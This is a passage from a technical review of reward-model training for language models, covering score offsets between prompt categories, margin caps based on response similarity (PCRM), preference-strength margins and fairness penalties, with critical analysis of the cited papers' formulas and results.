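| Ordinary | 43.8 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 36.6 | 3.09 | 89.7 | 31.3 |
| ODIN | 42.3 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 3.12 | 85.2 | 31.0 |
| PBC | 43.8 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 38.5 | 2.98 | 74.0 | 34.4 |
| ODIN + PBC | 45.6 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 3.21 | 89.1 | 30.6 |
| LPBC | 45.9 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 3.67 | 88.2 | 28.7 |

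PBC alone improves DROP and TruthfulQA by about two points each, but it slightly lowers BBH and MT-Bench and reduces accuracy on chat pairs by almost 16 points. Subtracting C can't change pairwise accuracy, so the added training term must have caused that decline. LPBC has the highest MT-Bench score, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the other corrected models. But its accuracy fell as the weights of the added terms rose from 0.01 to 0.1, a drawback that Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

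All five reward models are right on 29 to 34 percent of the safety pairs, which is worse than guessing, so they are poorly suited to testing a gap between helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the retraining. Using the retrained scores without subtracting C would show how much the subtraction contributes.

### Effects on training and data selection

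There is little direct evidence on normalizing a single reward model's scores by category. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one use. Training on 5 million newly collected prompts brought little benefit. About 90 percent of them scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the reward model already preferred the policy's response to a supposedly ideal one. The researchers therefore selected low-scoring prompts for PPO, first normalizing scores within each task domain so that domains with generally low scores would not supply most of the selection.

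Other recent papers normalize advantages by task or dataset in reinforcement learning on several tasks. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a system to route questions to different language models, subtracts each dataset's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation. If the advantages for each prompt already average zero, only the division has an effect. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), removing task-level normalization and task-balanced sampling together lowered the average score on long-document benchmarks from 57.58 to 56.05. The test doesn't separate their effects.

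In *GoLongRL*, task-level normalization combined with extra weight for difficult prompts raised the average from 62.2 to 63.0. The gain depended on a parameter in the difficulty estimate, and two of the four values tested gave averages of 61.3 and 61.5, below ordinary GRPO. The better balance between tasks therefore didn't reliably improve the trained model.

### Average quality across categories

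Category normalization gives the average response in every category a score of zero, so comparing normalized scores across categories assumes that these average responses are equally good. *MedGRPO* (2025), which trains a model to understand medical videos, deliberately makes a similar assumption. It transforms rewards so that median performance earns 0.5 on every combination of dataset and task, even though the raw median for the same task is about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. This is reasonable for balancing training, but it would be a poor way to pick the most accurate outputs from both datasets.

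Normalizing scores by category can lower the average quality of responses selected from a pool of several categories. Suppose two equally large categories have normally distributed true quality ratings, with means of 3 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5, and the scores match the ratings. Keeping the top 30 percent by raw score gives an average rating of 3.33. Keeping the top 30 percent by normalized score takes equal numbers from each category and gives an average of 3.08. Developers who want equal representation can keep the top 30 percent of each category without estimating means or standard deviations.

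Some score gaps between categories may reflect real differences in quality. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) finds that mathematics and coding examples in the instruction dataset SmolTalk mostly have reward scores of zero or higher, while the full range across tasks extends down to about −17. The paper interprets the high scores as a sign of reliable, well-structured prompts. Normalizing by task would remove that difference, whether or not the interpretation is right.

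Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length. All 17 released models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, but human helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the halves. For 10 of the models, the gap was clearly larger than the gap in human ratings, which supports a correction for prompt length.

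HH-RLHF contains only comparisons, so it can't be used for the same check on helpful and harmless prompts. Meta's researchers collected ratings on a seven-point scale for both kinds of prompt, and report that the Llama 2 reward models were well calibrated to them overall. But a safe response and a helpful response that are both rated 6 are equally good only if annotators used the scale the same way for both.

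## Limiting margins by the similarity of two responses

Category normalization adjusts the spread of scores after training, but developers can also control it during training by limiting the margins. The Bradley–Terry loss sets no limit, because for a pair with a single label it keeps falling as the margin grows, however similar the two responses are. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this produces large margins between similar responses and scores on an uncontrolled scale. Their Prior Constraints-based Reward Model (PCRM) gives each pair its own limit, based on the prior expectation that similar responses deserve similar scores.

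### A cap on each margin

This section writes Δ for the margin, because several of the methods below use m for something else. The PCRM loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ* − Δ) − log σ(Δ),

where Δ* is the pair's cap. The second term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The first is small while the margin is well below the cap and rises steeply once the margin passes it.

Zhou and colleagues derive the loss from the probability that the difference between the two responses lies between 0 and Δ*. They multiply the probability that it is above 0 by the probability that it is below Δ*, as if these were independent events, which they aren't. The mistake turns out to be harmless. If annotators perceive the margin plus logistic noise, as in the model described in the first section, the exact probability is

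σ(Δ) − σ(Δ − Δ*) = σ(Δ) · σ(Δ* − Δ) · (1 − e^(−Δ*)).

The last factor doesn't depend on the scores, so the exact derivation leads to the same training.

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

σ(Δ − Δ*) − σ(−Δ).

This is zero when Δ − Δ* = −Δ, so the loss is lowest at Δ = Δ*/2. Training widens margins below half the cap and narrows margins above it. With a cap of 5, for example, the loss is lowest at 2.5, and it pushes a margin of 0 upward about as hard as it pushes a margin of 5 downward. With a cap of 25, the push is negligible between 5 and 20, so the loss barely constrains the margin in that range.

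### Two measures of similarity

The cap falls as the similarity of the two responses, Sim, rises:

Δ* = β₁ / (Sim + β₂) + β₃.

The constant β₁ controls how strongly the cap depends on similarity, and β₃ shifts all the caps by the same amount. The constant β₂ is fixed at 0.001 and only prevents division by zero.

Zhou and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. The length ratio is the length of the shorter response divided by the length of the longer one. The cosine measure uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each response, together with the prompt, into a vector. The similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.5. The table gives the preferred margin, Δ*/2, for the constants that worked best in the experiments.

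| Similarity | Preferred margin, cosine (β₁ = 20, β₃ = −15) | Preferred margin, length ratio (β₁ = 10, β₃ = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

These limits are looser than the stated prior suggests. A margin of 2.5 means a 92 percent chance that an annotator prefers the better response, and that is the target for the most similar pairs in the data. The cap also has little effect where annotators disagree. If three in four prefer one response, the ordinary loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10, and the tightest cap in the table lowers this only to about 1.03. In practice, PCRM mainly restrains pairs with unanimous labels, which includes every pair in a dataset with one label per pair.

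### Accuracy and win rates

For dialogue, Zhou and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a dataset with 10,000 preference pairs. For summarization, they used 92,900 of OpenAI's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each reward model for three passes over the data, kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, and then trained a policy against it. GPT-4 judged the policy's responses against reference responses. As controls, they trained some reward models with random caps and others with one fixed cap for all pairs.

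| Reward model | Dialogue accuracy, % | Summarization accuracy, % | Dialogue win rate, % | Summarization win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | – | – | 55.77 | 41.83 |
| Ordinary loss | 54.93 | 72.20 | 60.13 | 70.53 |
| Random caps | 54.13 | 71.70 | 59.75 | 50.53 |
| Fixed cap | 54.40 | 71.70 | 60.71 | 52.21 |
| PCRM, length ratio | 55.87 | 72.50 | 62.30 | 71.87 |
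| PCRM, cosine | 56.53 | 72.60 | 62.61 | 72.52 |

PCRM is ahead in every column, and the cosine version does slightly better than the length ratio. But the accuracy gains are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of the reported dialogue accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 750, which suggests the test set had 750 pairs. If so, the cosine version got 12 more pairs right than the ordinary reward model. On summarization, where the test set had about 5,000 pairs, it got about 20 more right. If the two models disagreed on one pair in ten, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 pairs on dialogue and 23 on summarization.

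The choice of constants adds to this doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested ten combinations of β₁ and β₃ with each similarity measure on dialogue, and accuracy ranged from 51.60 to 56.53 percent. With cosine similarity, six of the ten settings did worse than the ordinary loss, and all ten averaged 54.7 percent, slightly below it. The length ratio was steadier, with nine settings above the ordinary loss and an average of 55.1 percent. The main accuracy reported for each measure is the best of its ten results, so the researchers seem to have chosen the constants on the same pairs they used for the final comparison. Reporting the highest of ten noisy results usually overstates a method's accuracy.

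The lowest accuracies came from β₁ = 10 and β₃ = −9, where the preferred margin for the most similar pairs is only 0.5. This setting applies the prior most strictly. But β₁ = 20 and β₃ = −19 give the same preferred margin at a similarity of 1, and their accuracy was 55.20 percent with both measures. The first setting may have done worse because it also restricts less similar pairs more.

The win rates have similar uncertainty. The dialogue evaluation used 805 instructions, so the gain of 2.48 points amounts to about 20 responses, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The researchers also generated the dialogue responses three times at each of several sampling temperatures. PandaLM, a model trained to judge responses, preferred the cosine version to the ordinary one at every temperature. Luck in sampling is therefore a less likely explanation, but repeated sampling from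 one policy doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

In summarization, the controls had a much larger effect. Random and fixed caps lowered accuracy by only half a point but lowered the win rate by 18 to 20 points, most of the way back to the starting policy's level. Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the margins, so these caps may have shrunk them so much that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. Training with a smaller KL weight would test this. If it restored the win rates, some of PCRM's advantage over the ordinary loss could also come from a better balance between reward and penalty, which developers can adjust without changing the reward model.

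### The DPO variant

Zhou and colleagues also added the cap to DPO, where the implied score of a response is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels from the margin, so the loss keeps the same form, with Δ now computed from the policy's probabilities. On dialogue, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 60.96 percent with ordinary DPO to 61.11 percent with the length ratio and 63.91 percent with the cosine measure. The win rate judged by PandaLM rose from 75.64 percent to 77.02 and 78.11 percent, respectively. DPO has no prompt offsets to correct, so any benefit must come from the changed margins.

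### Effects on category gaps

PCRM can't fix prompt offsets in ordinary reward models either. The cap depends on the text of the two responses, and the rest of the loss depends only on their margin, so the loss would be the same with or without the gap between the helpful and harmless midpoints in HH-RLHF.

The method can change a category's scale without making categories more alike. Suppose the responses in one category typically have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and those in another 0.8. The preferred margins are then 3.6 and 5.0, so the second category gets a wider scale and, under a KL penalty, is optimized more strongly. Unlike the fairness penalties in the next section, the loss does not compare margins across pairs. Zhou and colleagues trained separate reward models for dialogue and summarization, and they report no category means or spreads. Their plots of margin against similarity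 show fewer large margins between similar responses after training with a cap.

Differences in similarity may also come from prompt length. BERT encodes the prompt along with each response, so a long prompt makes the two vectors more alike. According to *Llama 2*, OpenAI's summarization comparisons average 336 tokens (word fragments) per prompt and 35 per response, so about 90 percent of the text in each pair is the same. A category with long prompts and short answers would have tighter caps even if its answers differed as much as those in other categories.

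The constants have to suit the embedding model, the task and the scale of the scores. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to set the constants for a new task and would prefer to learn the constraints from data. Setting the constants is harder for a dataset with many categories, since one set has to suit every category.

### Length bias

Annotators often prefer longer responses, and reward models learn this preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of Bradley–Terry reward models. The length-ratio cap could strengthen this bias. When two responses are equally long, length contributes nothing to the margin, so the tight cap limits only the effect of other qualities, such as accuracy or tone. When one response is twice as long as the other, length can contribute, and the preferred margin is three times wider.

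The cap is neutral, since it allows the same wide margin when the shorter response wins. It would favour long responses only if they win more often in the training data. Zhou and colleagues don't report response lengths or correct the win rates for length, so we can't tell from their results whether it does. Oddly, the length-ratio version beat the ordinary reward model on summarization according to GPT-4, but its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, fell from 25.10 to 22.76, below even the starting policy's score. Longer summaries or different wording could have caused the drop.

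### Similar responses with a decisive difference

The prior fails when a small change in the text makes a large difference in quality, such as one error in an otherwise correct program. Reasoning pairs often differ in this way, and Xie and colleagues found that the ordinary loss already gives them the weakest updates. PCRM would weaken these updates further as the margins approached the turning point. NormBT strengthens them and improves reasoning accuracy, which suggests that weakening them is the wrong approach for such prompts.

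By contrast, *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sets larger margins for similar responses. Its loss is −log σ(Δ − μ), where μ is higher when the responses are similar and the reward model's current scores for them are close. It calculates μ with optimal transport, which here matches the chosen responses in a batch to the rejected ones with the smallest total penalty. With a small Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, the paper reports a RewardBench average of 74.1 percent, against 64.5 for the ordinary loss and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1.

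This comparison is less decisive because the baseline results come from another paper. The published formulas also give very small margins. Each pair's transport weights add up to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs, and no transport cost exceeds 1, so μ can't exceed 0.016 in a batch of 64 pairs. A margin that small seems unlikely to raise accuracy by almost ten points, so either the code scales the margins differently or much of the gain comes from something else.

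### Margins from preference strength

Text similarity only roughly indicates how much better one response is than the other, which annotators can report directly. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators rated each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. The reward model's loss was −log σ(Δ − m), where the margin m depended on the rating. From the highest rating to the lowest, m was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in the smaller of two versions, and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the larger.

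This loss widens margins, whereas PCRM narrows them. If three annotators in four prefer a response and all rate the difference as slight, the larger version raises the margin that minimizes the loss from 1.1 to 1.8. The predicted probability of preference then rises to 86 percent, although the true share is still 75 percent. Meta's researchers observed that the larger margins pushed scores toward two extremes, and warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution.

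Accuracy on the helpfulness test set rose from 62.5 percent without the margin to 63.0 percent with the smaller version and 62.9 percent with the larger one. With the larger version, accuracy rose from 79.1 to 80.7 percent on pairs where one response was significantly better, but fell from 54.5 to 54.3 percent on near-ties. Accuracy rose slightly both when margins were stretched and when they were compressed, so it is a poor guide to which margins are right.

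Later results with preference strength are mixed:

- *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) used GPT-4 to label margins for part of HH-RLHF, and reports gains of 1.3 and 0.9 points on two tests.
- *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin because its benefit diminished as the dataset grew. Meta continued to filter out pairs with similar responses, which avoids the question of how to score them.
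- *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared losses on a 70-billion-parameter model. Adding the margin left the RewardBench average at 91.5 percent, but safety accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.6 while reasoning accuracy fell from 97.9 to 94.8. Multiplying each pair's loss by its preference strength instead raised the average to 92.7.
- Xie and colleagues found that the margin lowered the RewardBench average by about one point for both of the base models they tried, and suspect overfitting to noisy margin labels.

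Lambert notes that using preference strength in training has not become standard, and that most developers reduce the ratings to chosen and rejected. Setting the same target margin for every pair doesn't seem to help. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested a squared loss that pulls all margins toward one value. With this loss, the RewardBench average was 92.3 percent, compared with 93.8 for the ordinary loss.

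Like PCRM, these losses do not determine prompt offsets. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was trained using preference strength, and its scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The paper advises interpreting a score only alongside the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Act-Adaptive Margin

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin using the reward model's ability to generate text, which it retains from its original training, so it needs neither labels nor similarity measures. (This is not the *CHARM* paper on reward model calibration mentioned in the previous section.) In this method, called Act-Adaptive Margin, the required margin M is the log-probability the model assigns to the chosen response minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(Δ − M), plus a small term that trains the model to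 keep generating good responses.

Unlike the margin in Llama 2, M changes sign if the labels are swapped. The best Δ is therefore the log-odds of the preference plus M, so the final score partly rewards text that has a high probability under the model. The published formula sums log-probabilities over tokens, which would make M depend heavily on length and favour shorter responses. Averaging over tokens, as training software often does, would largely avoid this.

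Fang and colleagues designed the method for chatbots that play fictional characters. It raised agreement with human preferences from 56.5 to 68.6 percent on knowledge of the character and from 55.1 to 66.4 percent on the character's appeal, with about 4,600 to 4,900 expert-labelled pairs for each quality. Without the term that preserves text generation, agreement was 65.0 and 61.5 percent, so the margin accounts for most of the gain.

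They also tested it on general tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The RewardBench average rose from 87.4 percent with the ordinary loss to 90.5, compared with 88.2 when GPT-4o supplied the margins. Most of the improvement was in reasoning, which rose from 88.0 to 94.8 percent. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the average rose from 66.8 to 68.1, but mathematics fell from 85.7 to 75.0. The gains on role-playing and RewardBench are larger than PCRM's, but the two methods were tested with different base models and test sets. The results also don't show how the margins or mean scores of the categories changed.

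## Penalties that equalize margins across categories

PCRM limits each margin according to the two responses in that pair. Ouyang and colleagues, whose baseline reward model produced the HH-RLHF scores in the first section, instead penalize differences between the margins of different pairs. They want a single correction for length bias, social bias, and the gap between helpful and harmless scores.

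### Margins as a shared resource

The idea comes from resource allocation, the study of how to divide something limited, such as a network's bandwidth, among users. Maximizing total utility can leave some users with almost nothing, so engineers often also require the shares to be reasonably even. Ouyang and colleagues treat the margin m of each preference pair as its share. They define utility as the average of log σ(m), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, and fairness as how even the margins are.

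To measure evenness, they use a family of functions that Lan and three colleagues published in 2010. Let m₁ to mₙ be the margins of n pairs, and let sᵢ be margin i divided by the sum of all n margins. Then

F = sign(1 − τ) · [Σ sᵢ^(1−τ)]^(1/τ),

where the constant τ selects a member of the family. Multiplying all the margins by the same positive number doesn't change F, and for two pairs F rises as their margins get closer together. With τ = −1, the main setting, the formula reduces to

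F = (Σmᵢ)² / Σmᵢ² = n · J.

Here J is Jain's index, which Raj Jain and two colleagues proposed in 1984. It equals 1 when all the margins are equal, and 1/n when one pair has a positive margin and the others have margins of zero. In general, it equals 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the margins divided by their mean.

Fairness regularization adds this measure to the training objective, and the fairness coefficient multiplies by it:

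additive loss = −mean(log σ(m)) − αF

multiplicative loss = −mean(log σ(m)) · F^γ

The experiments typically use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

### Offsets and individual pairs

Both losses depend on the scores only through the margins, so adding a prompt offset changes neither of them. For the average helpful and harmless margins in HH-RLHF, 0.87 and 1.08,

J = (0.87 + 1.08)² / [2 · (0.87² + 1.08²)] ≈ 0.99.

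By this measure the two categories are already almost perfectly fair, although their midpoints are 2.9 apart. Making their average margins equal would raise J to 1 but could leave the midpoints just as far apart.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the categories as the recipients of the resource, but their formula allocates it to individual pairs and uses no category labels. Individual margins vary far more than category averages do. If the baseline's margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.98, and 73.8 percent of them are positive, their standard deviation is about 1.5 and J is about 0.29. The difference between the two category averages then accounts for half a percent of the variance. The penalty would therefore act almost entirely by evening out margins within each category.

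The gradient shows how it does this. When the margins have a positive sum, the fairness term pushes each margin in proportion to

1 − mᵢ/m*, where m* = Σm² / Σm.

The term raises margins below m* and lowers those above it. With the distribution above, m* is about 3.4, so the term raises about 94 percent of the margins. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same index to reduce social bias and puts the turning point at the average margin, but that is exact only when all the margins are equal.

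The penalty's push keeps growing as a margin becomes more negative, whereas the push from the ordinary loss never exceeds 1. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore receive the most extra weight, which helps if they are hard but correctly labeled and does harm if they are mislabeled. Equal margins are also a questionable goal. A well-calibrated model has a margin of 1.1 where three in four annotators agree and 2.2 where nine in ten do. These margins give J = 0.9, so the penalty would pull the model away from them.

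### Negative margins and the sign of the multiplicative loss

Jain's index is defined for nonnegative amounts, but about a quarter of the held-out HH-RLHF pairs have negative margins. Margins of 1 and −1 give J = 0, which is below the minimum of 1/2 for two nonnegative amounts. Margins of −1 and −1 give J = 1, the same as two correct margins of 1. If the margins in a batch have a negative sum, the fairness term pushes most of them further down. With the distribution above, the sum would be negative in about one in ten random groups of four pairs, but almost never in groups of 256.

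Group size also determines the strength of the additive penalty, because F = nJ can be as large as n. With α = 0.1 and all 256 pairs of a training batch in one group, αF could reach 25.6, while the ordinary loss is 0.69 when every margin is zero. With groups of four, αF couldn't exceed 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues don't specify how many pairs they use in each calculation. *Self-Debias* avoids this problem by penalizing −log J, where group size only adds a constant.

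The formula is also undefined for some margins. At τ = 0.5 it takes the square root of each share, which isn't a real number if the share is negative. At the start of DPO training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and F is 0/0. The code must therefore clip the margins or otherwise modify the formula, but the paper doesn't explain how.

A more basic problem with the multiplicative loss is that greater fairness increases it when τ = −1, because both of its factors are positive. For example, with two pairs and γ = 0.5, margins of 1 and 1 give an ordinary loss of 0.313 and F = 2, so the multiplicative loss is 0.443. Margins of 0 and 2 give an ordinary loss of 0.410 and F = 1, so the multiplicative loss is 0.410. The multiplicative loss is therefore lower for the unequal margins, even though the ordinary loss is lower for the equal ones.

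The error comes from the general objective, which maximizes utility times fairness. That works if utility is positive, but here utility is the logarithm of a probability, which is negative, so multiplying it by a larger number lowers it. Dividing by F^γ, or equivalently making γ negative, would give the intended effect, but the appendix reports testing only values of γ from 0 to 1.5. Either the code differs from the published formula, or the multiplicative models were trained to have less even margins.

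### Score distributions and accuracy

In plots of the HH-RLHF scores, the helpful and harmless distributions overlap more under both new losses than under the ordinary one. The plots show the same change for chat and safety prompts in RewardBench, and for responses of different lengths. But Ouyang and colleagues give mean scores only for the ordinary reward model, so readers can't calculate how much of the original gap remains or tell whether the margins also shrank.

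Since neither loss constrains the offsets, any narrowing of the gap must be a side effect of how the network fits the data. Suppose the final layer gives evasive wording a weight of −1, and responses to harmful requests contain on average three more units of it than other responses. That alone produces a gap of 3. If evening out the margins halved this weight, the gap would fall to 1.5. A different change in the weights could just as easily widen it.

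The plots also suggest that training only loosely determines the level of the scores. The ordinary model's HH-RLHF scores run from roughly −12 to 2, and the additive model's from roughly −2 to 10. If changing the loss can move both categories this much, a relative shift of two or three points between them could also be incidental.

Both new losses narrowed the gap, which counts in the method's favour. However, both comparisons use the same ordinary model, and if its gap happened to be unusually wide, almost any retrained model would look better. If the code for the multiplicative loss follows the published formula, then one loss encouraged even margins and the other discouraged them, yet both narrowed the gap. That would point to chance or some other cause. Training the ordinary model with several random seeds would show how much its gap varies by chance.

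The accuracy results are more complete. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | Helpful | Harmless | HH-RLHF average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.02 | 57.02 | 77.43 | 84.98 | 78.11 | 74.38 | 73.23 | 73.81 |
| Additive | 94.41 | 57.02 | 78.24 | 83.86 | 78.38 | 73.49 | 73.62 | 73.55 |
| Multiplicative | 94.41 | 53.29 | 76.76 | 85.53 | 77.50 | 74.30 | 73.62 | 73.96 |

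Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the new losses don't significantly change performance. That seems right for the averages, which stay within about 0.6 points of the ordinary model's, though the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. But on Chat-Hard, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, the multiplicative model scores 3.7 points lower than the ordinary one, which corresponds to 17 fewer correct answers out of 456 (243 rather than 260). If the two models disagreed on one pair in ten, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7, so the drop is probably real for these two models, though another training run might not reproduce it.

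### Data selection and DPO

Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses from a Llama 3 policy. They report that, on AlpacaEval 2.0, both new models picked better responses than the ordinary one, or equally good ones from fewer samples, and they attribute this to the fairer distribution of scores. But offsets and scale can't affect best-of-n sampling, so if the improvement is real, the new losses must have changed how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. The experiment doesn't test selection from a pool of helpful and harmless prompts, where closing the gap would matter.

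For DPO, they applied the same penalties to the margins computed from the policy's probabilities. R-DPO is an existing method that adds a length penalty to DPO. The AlpacaEval columns give length-corrected win rates in percent.

| Training method | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama 3, MT-Bench | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen2.5, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 14.34 | 5.93 | 13.47 | 5.69 |
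| DPO | 16.71 | 6.46 | 18.93 | 6.59 |
| DPO, additive | 20.48 | 6.70 | 21.05 | 7.24 |
| DPO, multiplicative | 21.10 | 6.58 | 19.72 | 7.00 |
| R-DPO | 20.87 | 6.48 | 19.95 | 7.05 |

Both penalties improve on DPO in every column. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The Llama 3 gains of roughly four points are about twice the standard error of the difference. The Qwen2.5 gains are smaller. The researchers varied α on the same two benchmarks, which may make the additive results look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

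Length could explain much of the gain. R-DPO does about as well by penalizing length alone, and the additive penalty raised Llama 3's length-corrected win rate by 3.8 points but its uncorrected win rate by only 1.5. A DPO margin adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so long responses can produce very large margins, and a penalty on uneven margins would limit them. The choice of fairness function made little difference, with five values of τ between −5 and 10 all giving length-corrected win rates between 19.7 and 20.5 percent.

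Since DPO has no prompt offsets, these gains don't show that the penalties fix category gaps. The training data also came from UltraFeedback and SHP rather than harmlessness comparisons, and neither benchmark tests whether a policy has become more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Later tests

The closest thing to an independent test is in *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025), which used the additive penalty as a baseline for its own method of reducing bias. The researchers trained two language models on about 15,400 pairs of biased and unbiased reasoning. Compared with plain DPO, the penalty raised average accuracy from 47.5 to 50.1 percent for one model and from 58.4 to 62.0 percent for the other. Results on individual tests were inconsistent. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the first model's accuracy rose from 50.4 to 67.9 percent, but its bias score worsened from 5.6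 to 9.3. The second model's bias score improved from 8.8 to 7.9, but its accuracy fell. Agreement on chatbot comparisons fell for both models. Other existing methods averaged about 77 percent, although researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own method.

*Self-Debias* provides less information about the penalty itself because its second training stage introduced DPO and the fairness term together. That stage raised the average over eight benchmarks from 80.6 to 80.8 percent, a small improvement even if the fairness term was responsible for all of it. Both papers study policies and social bias, so they don't show whether the penalty closes a gap between helpful and harmless reward scores.

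### Penalties that use category labels

Developers can equalize categories more directly by using category labels. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) constrains the average predicted probability of the preferred response to be similar across demographic groups. During training, the weight on each constraint rises when the model violates it. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so negative margins cause no difficulty. With this constraint, a Gemma model's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. The comparison is with the original language model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the preference training.

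This method can't correct offsets either, because the predicted probability, σ(m), depends only on the margin m. The average HH-RLHF margins correspond to probabilities of about 70 percent for helpful pairs and 75 percent for harmless ones. They would already satisfy a constraint that allowed a difference of five percentage points, even though the midpoints are 2.9 apart.

A penalty has to use the scores themselves to affect the offset. *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* (2025) proposes minimizing the mutual information between scores and categories, which measures how well a prompt's category can be predicted from its score. It is zero only if every category has the same distribution of scores. In HH-RLHF, a score of −1 suggests a helpful prompt and a score of −6 a harmless one, so the penalty would be large until the two distributions overlapped.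 The paper reports a smaller disparity on HH-RLHF after PPO, and improved fairness across the 19 harm categories of another safety dataset. However, the experiments also added an exploration reward to PPO, so it is harder to attribute the change in the policy to the penalty.

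## Whether prompt-level score differences carry real information

When all the responses to a prompt score low, training may have accidentally given that prompt a low offset, or the responses may be bad. Most of the corrections described so far remove the difference in either case. This makes scores more comparable if the offset is accidental, but discards information if the difference in quality is real. Human ratings and pass/fail tests can help distinguish the two cases.

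### Predicting a prompt's mean score

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that offsets are quite predictable from the prompt, which they would not be if they were random leftovers of training. The researchers took 1,000 prompts each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored them. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict a prompt's mean score from an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that a separate model computes from the prompt's text.

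On unseen prompts, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in mean scores for one reward model, 29 to 45 percent for another and 22 to 44 percent for the third, depending on which language model wrote the responses. The predictions were usually weaker within a single category. In mathematics, they explained at most 18 percent of the variance for one reward model, and for one language model's responses they did worse than a constant guess. Part of the overall predictability therefore comes from differences between categories.

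Prompt levels are systematic but could still be wrong. For example, a reward model that added one point for every question mark in the prompt would have perfectly predictable offsets unrelated to quality. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they call speculation. Training data usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a reward model may generalize best by scoring all prompts on one scale, which would make the levels meaningful. Or the reward model may learn that some responses, such as refusals, are bad whatever the prompt. Prompts for which a refusal is the right answer, such as many harmlessness prompts in HH-RLHF, would then get levels that are too low.

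The paper's main application doesn't help decide between these explanations. It sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted mean score after subtracting a penalty for compute. This works well, but a prompt's offset is the same for all five language models, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Good routing therefore shows that differences between language models on a given prompt are predictable, but it doesn't show whether score levels are comparable across prompts.

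### Agreement between prompts and within them

The between-prompt variance share is the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. It is 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score, and 0 if prompt averages differ no more than those of random groups of responses. Let S_r be this share for a reward model's scores and S_h the share for human ratings of the same responses. Let ρ_B be the correlation between the prompts' score levels and their rating levels, and ρ_W the correlation between the deviations from those levels. The correlation between scores and ratings over the whole pool is then

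ρ = ρ_B √(S_r S_h) + ρ_W √((1 − S_r)(1 − S_h)).

Pairwise accuracy reflects only ρ_W. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example where the other term dominates. A language model judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. The second term of the formula can't exceed ρ_W, so at least 0.20 of the overall correlation must come from agreement about prompt levels.

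That agreement about prompt levels did not help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. The judge's choices achieved only 21.0 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, partly because its coarse scores tied in 67 percent of comparisons. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised the figure from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Agreement about prompt levels is useful for pooled selection, provided the labels are comparable across prompts.

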